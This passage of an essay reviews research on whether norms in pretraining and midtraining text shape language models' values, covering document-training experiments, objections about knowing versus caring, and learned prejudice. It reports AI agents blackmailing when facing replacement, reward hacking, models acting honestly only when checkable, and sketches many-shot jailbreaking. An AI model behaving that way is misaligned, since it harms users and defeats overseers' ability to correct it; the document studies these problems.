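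Such a comparison wouldn't settle whether stating a value teaches more than showing it, because these stories often state values and reasons outright. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction partly because a narrator can explain a character's decisions, and many of the stories include an inner monologue about setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. The sentence about Tom and the dog has no such explanation or monologue. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

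### The same conduct with different reasons

The same behavior is often consistent with several values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used cheese preferences to test whether stated reasons affect which value a model infers. They midtrained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the preferences without explaining them.

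The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples of conduct were the same for both models, so the documents must have caused the difference.

This is some of the best evidence that explicit talk about values can help a model interpret conduct that comes without comment, much as calling Tom a sneak early in a story affects how a reader sees what he does next. But the effect is uneven. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They pointed out that documents praising affordability might make a model favor cheap things even without any cheese conversations. To find out whether the two kinds of training work together, they calculated

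joint effect = *T*(both) − *T*(conversations only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

where *T* is how strongly a model's answers express the value. The result is positive if the documents change what the model learns from the conversations, beyond what each does separately. With six models and two values, there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally so, and five could have been zero. In three of the models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them.

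Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, misconduct by AI agents that face replacement. They wrote guidance explaining, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, then midtrained models on documents about that guidance and fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In tests, misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. For Qwen2.5-32B, the documents also cut the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of about 40. But the documents totaled 41 million tokens, so the method still required a lot of explicit text.

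### Rules, reasons and worked examples

Li and colleagues then compared three ways of stating the same five rules. One version gave only the rules. A second explained the values behind them, and a third, about as long as the second, divided them into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the rules alone.

Reasons worked better than subrules at reducing one particular fault, reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. The matched lengths make this a fairer comparison than most. However, all three versions state what the model should do, so the comparison doesn't test whether text has to be explicit.

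Baines and colleagues came closer to testing the difference between telling and showing. In their invented world, an AI assigns ships' crews to trading voyages under a charter that shares out the work, for instance by preferring crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Half of their usual midtraining documents worked through a case, with named crews and figures, and the other half described the rules and why dispatchers follow them. In one experiment, they replaced all the worked cases with an equal amount of description.

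They then fine-tuned each model on assignments where the charter's choice was also the cheapest, and tested it on assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 22 percent of the test assignments after midtraining on unrelated text, 37 percent after descriptions alone, and 65 percent after the usual mixture. Worked cases thus accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

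This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that demonstrations did little until the assistant explained itself more fully. Each team compared a combination with one of its parts. Kutasov and colleagues added reasoning to demonstrations, while Baines and colleagues added demonstrations to description, and both additions helped. Description and demonstration are also hard to separate in the sample documents from the invented world. The worked case states the rule it applies, and the supposedly general description includes a short example with two named crews.

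### Documents that avoid telling the model what to value

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used reports in which respected institutions routinely consider animal welfare and get better results. They deliberately left out moral instructions, such as telling the reader to care about animals. They compared training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these reports with training it on about the same number of questions and answers in which an assistant responds compassionately.

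On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the one trained on answers scored 40.4 percent. This gap may not show that models learn a value better when text assumes it than when text teaches it, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. The documents also referred to values explicitly, repeating phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", so they were more like an editorial that takes a position for granted than a plain description of someone feeding a dog.

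The advantage was also no longer significant after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, when the two models scored 52.2 and 51.7 percent.

### Reciting a value and acting on it

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits, comparing documents that described the traits with conversations in which an assistant displayed them. The documents were much better at teaching the model to list the traits when asked. The conversations changed the model's behavior more reliably, improving results on every safety test, while the documents improved results on most. Early versions of the model could describe the traits but didn't consistently show them in conversation.

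Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection, with models that recalled the constitution better also tending to blackmail less. The difference may come from how the documents were written, since the Google DeepMind team got poor results for weeks before it found an approach that worked. In the successful versions, each document had a plan for which trait to illustrate, what the model would do and how to convey the reason. The reason could come from a quotation, an observer's inference or the consequences of the action, and the team didn't compare these methods.

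A model can learn a value well and still stop acting on it. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, Baines and colleagues' largest model followed it in 90 percent of the cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favor the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13 percent of these cases, although it still answered questions about the rules correctly and claimed to put rules above profit. In another experiment, a model trained by trial and error sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

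The agents that Li and colleagues trained were more resistant. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the good conversations for Qwen2.5-32B with bad ones, misconduct rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents and reached 65 percent without them. The reasons stated in the documents gave some protection, but a small share of bad conversations still had a large effect.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another failure, an attempt to keep a model that learned reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) from misbehaving more generally. Researchers wrote documents, totaling about 200 million tokens, in which people come to see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety. In the study of insecure code, a harmless reason for the flawed code did largely prevent broad misbehavior, but the reason was part of each request. An explanation may work better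 next to the conduct it explains than in a document the model was trained on earlier.

How people describe a value may also be a poor guide to what a model learns from it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the change, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45.

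### Two tests of the same documents

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large positive result, in models trained from scratch. The researchers generated documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves either well or badly. Each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative. A model trained with the good examples chose the worse of two actions on 9 percent of test questions, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without them. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

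OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a larger model. One was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, one on the same number of the bad documents, and one on neither.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Documents | About 1 percent of the text throughout pretraining and midtraining | About 340 million tokens after pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
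| Later training | Chat examples and pairs of better and worse answers, some about safety | Reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training |
| Tests | Questions with two possible actions | The same questions, plus realistic chats and agent tasks |

On the two-action questions, OpenAI's models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good documents first, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents did about equally well. On the agent tasks, which included impossible programming problems that can lead a model to cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

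The difference in results probably has more to do with the kind of test than with the timing of the documents. OpenAI found that, within the same models, the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents for each of many test questions, and even the questions without their own documents covered similar dangers in the same format. They also kept most of the benefit when they added the documents only near the end of training. The later training may matter too, since OpenAI used it to teach its models to reason about mathematics and code, but neither study varied that training enough to separate its effect from that of model size.

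OpenAI's chat tests also compared models trained on documents about AIs behaving well, on documents about AIs behaving badly, and on neither. The models trained on bad behavior did as well as or better than those trained on neither, and on one test they did better than those trained on good behavior. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject may have made the model more alert to it, however the AI in the documents behaved. If so, a text's influence depends less on which conduct it presents as good than on whether it raises the subject, and counting its norms would be a poor way to measure that influence.

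Both teams used documents that give reasons, so comparing their results can't show whether the reasons helped. Testing that would require training on the same documents with the reasons removed.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies varies only how explicitly a text conveys a value. An experiment could do so by writing a short account of someone's conduct in four versions, one that states a moral judgment, one that gives a reason, one that does both, and one that does neither.

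| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judgment | Dana deleted a client's file by mistake. When he asked for it, she told him. | Dana deleted a client's file by mistake. When he asked for it, she told him, so that he could restore a copy in time. |
| Moral judgment | Dana deleted a client's file by mistake. When he asked for it, she told him. Hiding it would have been wrong. | Dana deleted a client's file by mistake. When he asked for it, she told him. Hiding it would have been wrong, because he could restore a copy only if he knew in time. |

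Researchers would write thousands of such accounts about different people and mistakes, and add neutral detail to the shorter versions so that all four were the same length. Readers who saw only one version of each account would say what norm, if any, it conveyed. The researchers would keep only the accounts in which readers found the same norm in every version. Otherwise, a weak result for the plainest version might only mean that it conveyed no norm.

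They would then mix each set into ordinary text, train several copies of the same base model on it, and give all the copies the same chat training. The effect of stating the judgment would be

(average score of the two versions with a judgment) − (average score of the two versions without one)

and the same calculation across the columns would give the effect of the reason. A fifth set could state the rule without describing anyone's conduct. A sixth could describe people who hide their mistakes and get away with it, to check whether models learn from the conduct or, as OpenAI's result suggests, merely from the topic.

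Researchers could test whether the model knows the norm by asking it to judge a nurse who conceals a wrong dose, and whether it has adopted the norm by checking if the Assistant admits its own mistakes. They should repeat both tests after further ordinary training, since that erased the advantage of the animal documents. Training models from scratch for this would take a lot of computing time, because each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, but midtraining an existing model would take much less.

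If the researchers also varied the amount of text, they could estimate how many unstated examples teach as much as one stated example. That number would make the undercount easier to interpret. As a hypothetical example, if unstated norms were twenty times as common in a corpus as stated ones and each taught a tenth as much, they would contribute twice as much to what the model learns. If each taught only a hundredth as much, they would contribute a fifth as much. A count of overt moral language would still miss most of the norms in that case, but the missed norms would account for little of what the model learns.

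## Does norm-rich text mean that models learn human values?

The claim that pretraining teaches models human values is stronger if ordinary text is full of unstated norms and a model learns a little from each. How much stronger depends on the rest of the argument, since the presence of norms in text does not establish the claim by itself.

### The argument, step by step

Millidge, Belrose and Pope, and Cosmos Institute defend different versions of the claim, but their reasoning has a common outline:

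1. People write under norms, which affect what they say and how others respond.
2. A model predicts their writing better if it has learned those norms.
3. Pretraining on enough writing therefore produces a detailed model of human values.
4. Later training can draw on that model, so developers don't have to build an understanding of values from nothing.

Millidge thinks that understanding values is easy compared with acting effectively in the world. Most people can tell that a famine is bad, though few could end one. Young children know when they dislike what is happening long before they can do much about it. He also points to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during later training. Developers often build one by adding a small component to a pretrained model, which suggests that the pretrained model has already learned much of what it takes to judge answers.

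In a passage that Mikhail Samin quotes in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Belrose and Pope also say that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

Cosmos Institute makes the boldest claim about later training, that it mostly selects among tendencies the model already has from pretraining. The essay names two findings that would count against this view. One is that base models are no more inclined toward human behavior under some prompts than under others. The other is that developers can align a system that has never encountered human-made data as easily as they can align a language model. The second would be hard to test fairly, because nobody could use words to explain honesty to a system that had never seen language.

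Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic still. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he writes that AI systems are basically coming to do what people intend, though he isn't fully convinced. His evidence includes how nice he finds current systems. Those systems have been through every stage of training, so we can't tell from their niceness how much pretraining contributed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough, but the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

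Plentiful implicit norms would help some steps of the argument much more than others.

| Step | What plentiful implicit norms would add |
|---|---|
| People write under norms | Direct support, even from text that never mentions morality |
| Learning the norms improves prediction | Some support, although shallower patterns also improve prediction |
| Pretraining produces a detailed model of values | Coverage of norms that people follow but seldom discuss |
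| Later training draws on that model | Very little |

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth estimated a 70 percent chance that training for prediction produces a simple internal representation of human values, as neural networks form for trees. If it does, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that later training makes the system act on that representation. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 percent. If a survey of implicit norms made the representation certain, the total would rise only to between 10 and 20 percent. Wentworth wrote before chatbots were common and may have been too pessimistic about later training, but anyone who considers it the less likely of the two steps will reach a similar result.

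### The genie that knows and doesn't care

The best-known objection is older than today's language models and was summed up on LessWrong in 2013 with the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care." Suppose that programmers give a simple machine a goal, such as making paper clips, and the machine improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are. It will then understand that they didn't want it to melt down their cars for wire. But it still acts on its original goal, and understanding their wishes gives it no reason to replace that goal.

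This version of the objection depends on a system getting its goal before it understands people. Language models learn a great deal about people in pretraining, before developers train them to behave as assistants. Matthew Barnett drew a related lesson in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post about GPT-4. Developers can ask such a model whether an outcome is acceptable and get an answer much like a thoughtful person's, so they have a usable description of human values before they build anything more powerful. Barnett argued only that specifying these values had proved easier than some had expected, not that GPT-4 cares about them.

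Samin accepts that a capable AI will easily understand human values, but denies that understanding them makes them its goals. Training adjusts a model toward whatever scores well. When a rater can check the answers, a model that aims to be honest and one that aims only for high scores will both answer honestly, and both benefit from knowing what honesty requires. If training later produces a more capable way of choosing actions inside the same model, Samin sees no reason for it to keep the earlier one's values, since systems with many different goals could score equally well.

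Wentworth describes how training on human feedback might go better. The feedback only approximates what people value, and it contains errors. A model could do well on it by acting on its existing idea of human values, or do slightly better by learning the raters' habits, including their mistakes. For the better outcome, the feedback has to be accurate enough to point toward human values but too noisy for the model to learn those habits, and Wentworth allows that there may be no such middle range.

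Some alignment researchers add that experience corrects a model's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken values. A model with the wrong train times will miss trains and can work out why. A model that has learned to please people instead of helping them won't see a similar failure, because pleasing users is its goal.

The best reply is that this picture separates knowledge from goals more sharply than language models do. Byrnes observed that a pretrained model has no clear distinction between expecting a word and wanting it. On Cosmos Institute's account, later training makes the model much more likely to play one kind of character that it could already play, and doesn't have to give an indifferent mind a reason to care.

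Some experiments fit this account. In one, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model also improved on 44 evaluations that differed from the training, including tests of deception and of flattering users. Such broad improvement would presumably be harder to produce if each good habit had to be trained separately. But the researchers rewarded the traits directly, so the result shows that good conduct can spread beyond the training tasks and doesn't show that norms in ordinary text produced it.

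The evidence is mixed on how long tendencies from pretraining last. Tice and colleagues cite work on "alignment elasticity", which found that models resist further training and slip back toward their earlier behavior. That would help preserve good tendencies from pretraining, but it would also make bad ones harder to remove. However, OpenAI compared models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. On tests unlike those documents, additional reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did.

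Byrnes finds many of Belrose and Pope's arguments plausible for systems trained like the language models of 2023, though he finds some pessimistic arguments plausible too. He thinks their essay wouldn't apply to an AI trained in a substantially different way. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics rewards a model for getting results, whether or not a person would have acted as it did. The more of a model's conduct comes from such training, the less its developers can infer about it from the norms in its pretraining text.

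Having more implicit norms in the training text can't resolve this objection, because they would improve the genie's understanding of people, which both sides already expect to be good.

### What people do and what they approve of

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren distinguished two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as when nearly all drivers speed on a road where the residents complain about it.

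In one of their experiments, people returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill on the windshield. Some first saw a man drop a handbill on the floor. When the garage was already littered, seeing him do it raised the share of people who littered from 32 to 54 percent. When the garage was clean, it lowered the share from 14 to 6 percent, apparently because one piece of litter on a clean floor made people notice that most others hadn't littered. People therefore inferred a different norm from the same act depending on the surroundings.

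This creates a problem for learning values from descriptions. A model trained to predict text learns how often people do things, and people often do what they disapprove of. Even condemning a practice can show how common it is. Cialdini later tested signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossilized wood. Visitors stole about 8 percent of the marked pieces when a sign lamented that many past visitors had taken wood, and less than 2 percent when a sign only asked them not to take any. Both signs expressed disapproval of theft, but the first also told visitors that it was common.

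Apologies, excuses and punishments help a learner distinguish what people usually do from what they think they should do. In an invented example, a corpus describes 1,000 deliveries, of which 600 are late. Lateness is the norm by frequency, but sellers apologize for 240 of the late deliveries (40 percent) and only 4 of the 400 punctual ones (1 percent). This difference shows that sellers think they owe customers punctuality, even though most deliveries are late. Implicit norms strengthen the argument most here, because few of these reactions need a moral word.

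Reactions tell a learner what people approve of, but what people approve of may not be right. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that no amount of data about behavior can entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers trace this point to David Hume, and Spizzirri makes it part of his case against specifying values for AI. For example, American newspapers before the Civil War printed notices offering rewards for people who had escaped from slavery. A model that learned from those notices that escaping was an offense and that returning someone deserved thanks would have understood the advertisers' norms correctly, even though those norms were wrong.

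People who learn morality from their parents and neighbors have the same problem, yet some of them came to reject slavery. They drew on other ideas in their society, including its talk of liberty, and on the accounts of people who had been enslaved. A training corpus contains those texts too, along with centuries of argument about how to settle conflicts between such ideas. Because of the gap, counting norms can't establish which ones deserve to survive criticism, but a model might still learn to criticize the norms it has learned.

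The disagreement is also partly about what "human values" means. Barnett's argument concerns the judgments people would give if asked today. Samin uses a more demanding standard, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Text about everyday conduct is good evidence of people's current judgments but much weaker evidence of what they would want under those conditions.

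A study described by Cosmos Institute compared base models with their further-trained versions on thousands of decisions that people had made in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people return favors and retaliate, the base models predicted the decisions better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. They seem to have learned from pretraining how people actually treat one another, including how they take revenge. The further-trained versions did better in single-round games, where people stay closer to what game theory recommends. Game theory recommends what serves a player's interests, which may not be moral.

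### Saints, swindlers and the choice between them

A corpus contains the norms of monks, gang members and corporate lawyers, as well as novels whose narrators admire murderers. A model that predicts all this text well has learned many value systems, so the claim that it has learned "human values" does not specify which ones it will act on.

The mix is also uneven. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examined a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had received only minimal training to behave well. The researchers asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, and compared the values in the summaries with those in the originals. In one case, the model described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, replacing the view in a government document with one more common in the United States. A model may therefore have learned a norm and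 still express a different one that is more frequent in its training text.

Defenders of the claim can reply that choosing among value systems is much easier than creating one. Picking one item from a list of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Samin guesses that a full description of human values would take less than a gigabyte, or eight billion yes-or-no answers. If a model has already learned most of that description in pretraining, a fairly small amount of later training might be enough to choose a value system. That would help explain why a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior in models that had learned to write insecure code.

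The calculation assumes that each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Feedback does this well when the candidates act differently, as a kind doctor and a cruel one do. But if a boss sees only the cases that can be checked, the boss's feedback can't distinguish an employee who is always honest from one who is honest only when the boss could catch a lie. A model has probably learned both characters, because both are common in fiction and in real workplaces.

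Later training does push models toward virtuous characters. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which Yi and colleagues had models play characters at four moral levels, from virtuous to villainous. The less virtuous the character, the less faithfully the models played it, and they tended to make scheming villains merely aggressive. Yi and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest that stories about helpful people are also more common in the training text, but offer no direct evidence. Giving the same roles to base models, which haven't had safety training, would help show how much that training contributes. The bee and crow stories are better evidence that a character's resemblance to the Assistant affects whether the Assistant takes on that character's habits.

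A prompt can also undo this choice. Rigby and colleagues describe many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The more examples the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to comply with the next harmful request. It behaves as if the examples were the opening of a different story, from which it had inferred what sort of character it was playing.

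Even the chosen character may have undesirable traits that came from the same text. Cosmos Institute cites Anthropic research that found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test, and the researchers traced such patterns largely to pretraining. Cosmos Institute finds this somewhat reassuring, because desperate people also cut corners and employers know how to reduce the pressure on them. But a model works faster than any employee and runs in thousands of copies, so the same fault can do damage that employers have no experience with.

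Spizzirri doubts that there is a single right system to choose. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that there are many human values, such as liberty and equality, and that they can't all be measured on one scale. Developers can prefer an honest assistant to a swindling one without solving that problem, but they still have to decide what the assistant should say about Australian gun laws, and they can't get that decision from the text. Millidge concedes this by leaving open whose values developers should choose and how to combine them.

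### Prejudice by the same route

If models can learn decency from text that never mentions it, they can learn contempt that way too. The earliest well-known demonstration used much simpler programs than today's models. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from which words appear near each other. Their vectors came from 840 billion tokens of web text. For each word, they calculated

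association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Flowers had more pleasant associations than insects, and names common among white Americans had more pleasant associations than names common among Black Americans. A similar calculation compared occupations with words for women and men, and the results had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women who worked in each occupation. The same method recovered a harmless taste, a prejudice and a fact about the labor market, and a reader could not tell from the numbers alone which was which.

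Children's books show how such patterns can enter text that adults consider wholesome. *What We Teach about Race and Gender* (Adukia et al., 2023) used computer programs to analyze the pictures and words in a century of award-winning American children's books. Female characters made up a larger share of the people in the pictures than in the text, so a language model trained only on the words would encounter fewer women and girls than a child who also looked at the pictures. A learner can find more boys than girls in these books even if none of them states that boys matter more.

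Current models produce similar patterns in their own stories. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) reports her laboratory's exploratory comparison of fiction by five AI systems. Stories about Black characters used the same stereotypical names across models. Indigenous characters repeatedly appeared as guardians of the environment, even after the researchers told the models to avoid stereotypes. That stereotype is flattering, which may be why training against insults hasn't removed it. Elkins cautions that studies of this kind don't isolate a cause, so later training may have caused some of the pattern.

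This objection partly supports the argument it challenges. Few of the web pages used to train the word vectors can have stated that some names are nicer than others, yet the vectors captured that association from ordinary usage. If a program that only counted neighboring words could learn an unstated attitude, a far more capable model should be able to learn unstated norms of courtesy. Defenders of the argument can add that text also contains norms against prejudice, which later training can strengthen.

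However, people usually convey a stereotype without stating it, through who comforts the baby or who gets the speaking parts, but oppose it explicitly, by calling it unfair or demeaning. If implicit norms greatly outnumber explicit ones, stereotypes could outnumber objections to them by a similar margin. Nobody appears to have measured this. Such an imbalance would be a good reason to record which norms a corpus conveys as well as how many, and removing hateful words from the corpus wouldn't correct it.

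### Many faint cues or a few clear statements

The remaining objection is that the amount of norm-bearing text may hardly matter, because one clear statement of a norm could teach a model more than a thousand passages that only hint at it.

Suppose a learner considers two explanations of people's conduct equally likely, and each hint is 1.1 times as probable under the correct one. After *n* independent hints, the odds in favor of the correct explanation are 1.1ⁿ to 1. A clear statement that is 20 times as probable under the correct explanation moves the odds to 20 to 1. It takes 32 hints to do the same, since 1.1³² is about 21. If a corpus has a hundred hints for every clear statement, the learner would therefore learn more from the hints. Language models don't learn by this exact rule, but it gives a rough idea of how many weak hints can outweigh a clear statement.

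The result depends on hints that favor the correct explanation at least slightly. A hint that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1, so adding more hints like it doesn't help. For example, people might object to lying itself or only to being fooled. Stories in which a lie comes out and the victim is furious fit both explanations, however many of them a model reads. A passage in which someone refuses to tell a lie that nobody could ever discover would help, as would a sentence stating that lying is wrong even when it succeeds. Stated reasons are most useful in cases like this, as Li and colleagues found when different explanations of the same cheese preferences led models to different values.

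Hints also have errors in common. When writers share a stereotype, their stories aren't independent observations, and adding more of them would make a learner more confident without making it more accurate.

But clear statements depend on background knowledge that they don't supply. "Treat your guests fairly" means little to a reader who doesn't know what guests expect, what hosts usually do, or which differences in treatment would offend someone. A model learns most of that from ordinary descriptions. Even the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch learned from plenty of ordinary text along with the special documents. So explicit statements may succeed in later training because the model has already learned implicit norms in pretraining, and their success doesn't show that a model could do without those norms.

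### If implicit norms are plentiful, and if they are scarce

Suppose a careful survey let readers answer "none", compared each passage with a neutral one, and still found implicit norms in a large share of ordinary text. The claim that models gain knowledge of human values would then no longer depend on overt moral talk. Developers would also have less reason to fear that a filter could accidentally remove most of the moral content from a corpus, since the norms would be spread over many kinds of text.

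The same finding would mean that they couldn't easily filter out the bad norms. It wouldn't affect the genie objection. Someone who was 90 percent sure that models learn human values and 20 percent sure that they adopt the values they learn should mainly raise the first number, which can't rise much.

Even if the survey found few implicit norms, there would still be evidence that models learn human values, because the base models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested could judge everyday norms well. Those models would have to have learned the norms mostly from explicit moral talk, or else from a small number of implicit examples. Either explanation would favor the view that quality matters more than quantity, and would make it more plausible that developers can teach values with a modest set of well-chosen documents.

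Scarcity would also make it more likely that models learn contested norms better than settled ones. Researchers could test this by asking several communities which norms they debate and which they take for granted, then comparing how well base models predict people's reactions to violations of each kind. The answers would also give evidence about norms that people never write down, which no count of text can include.
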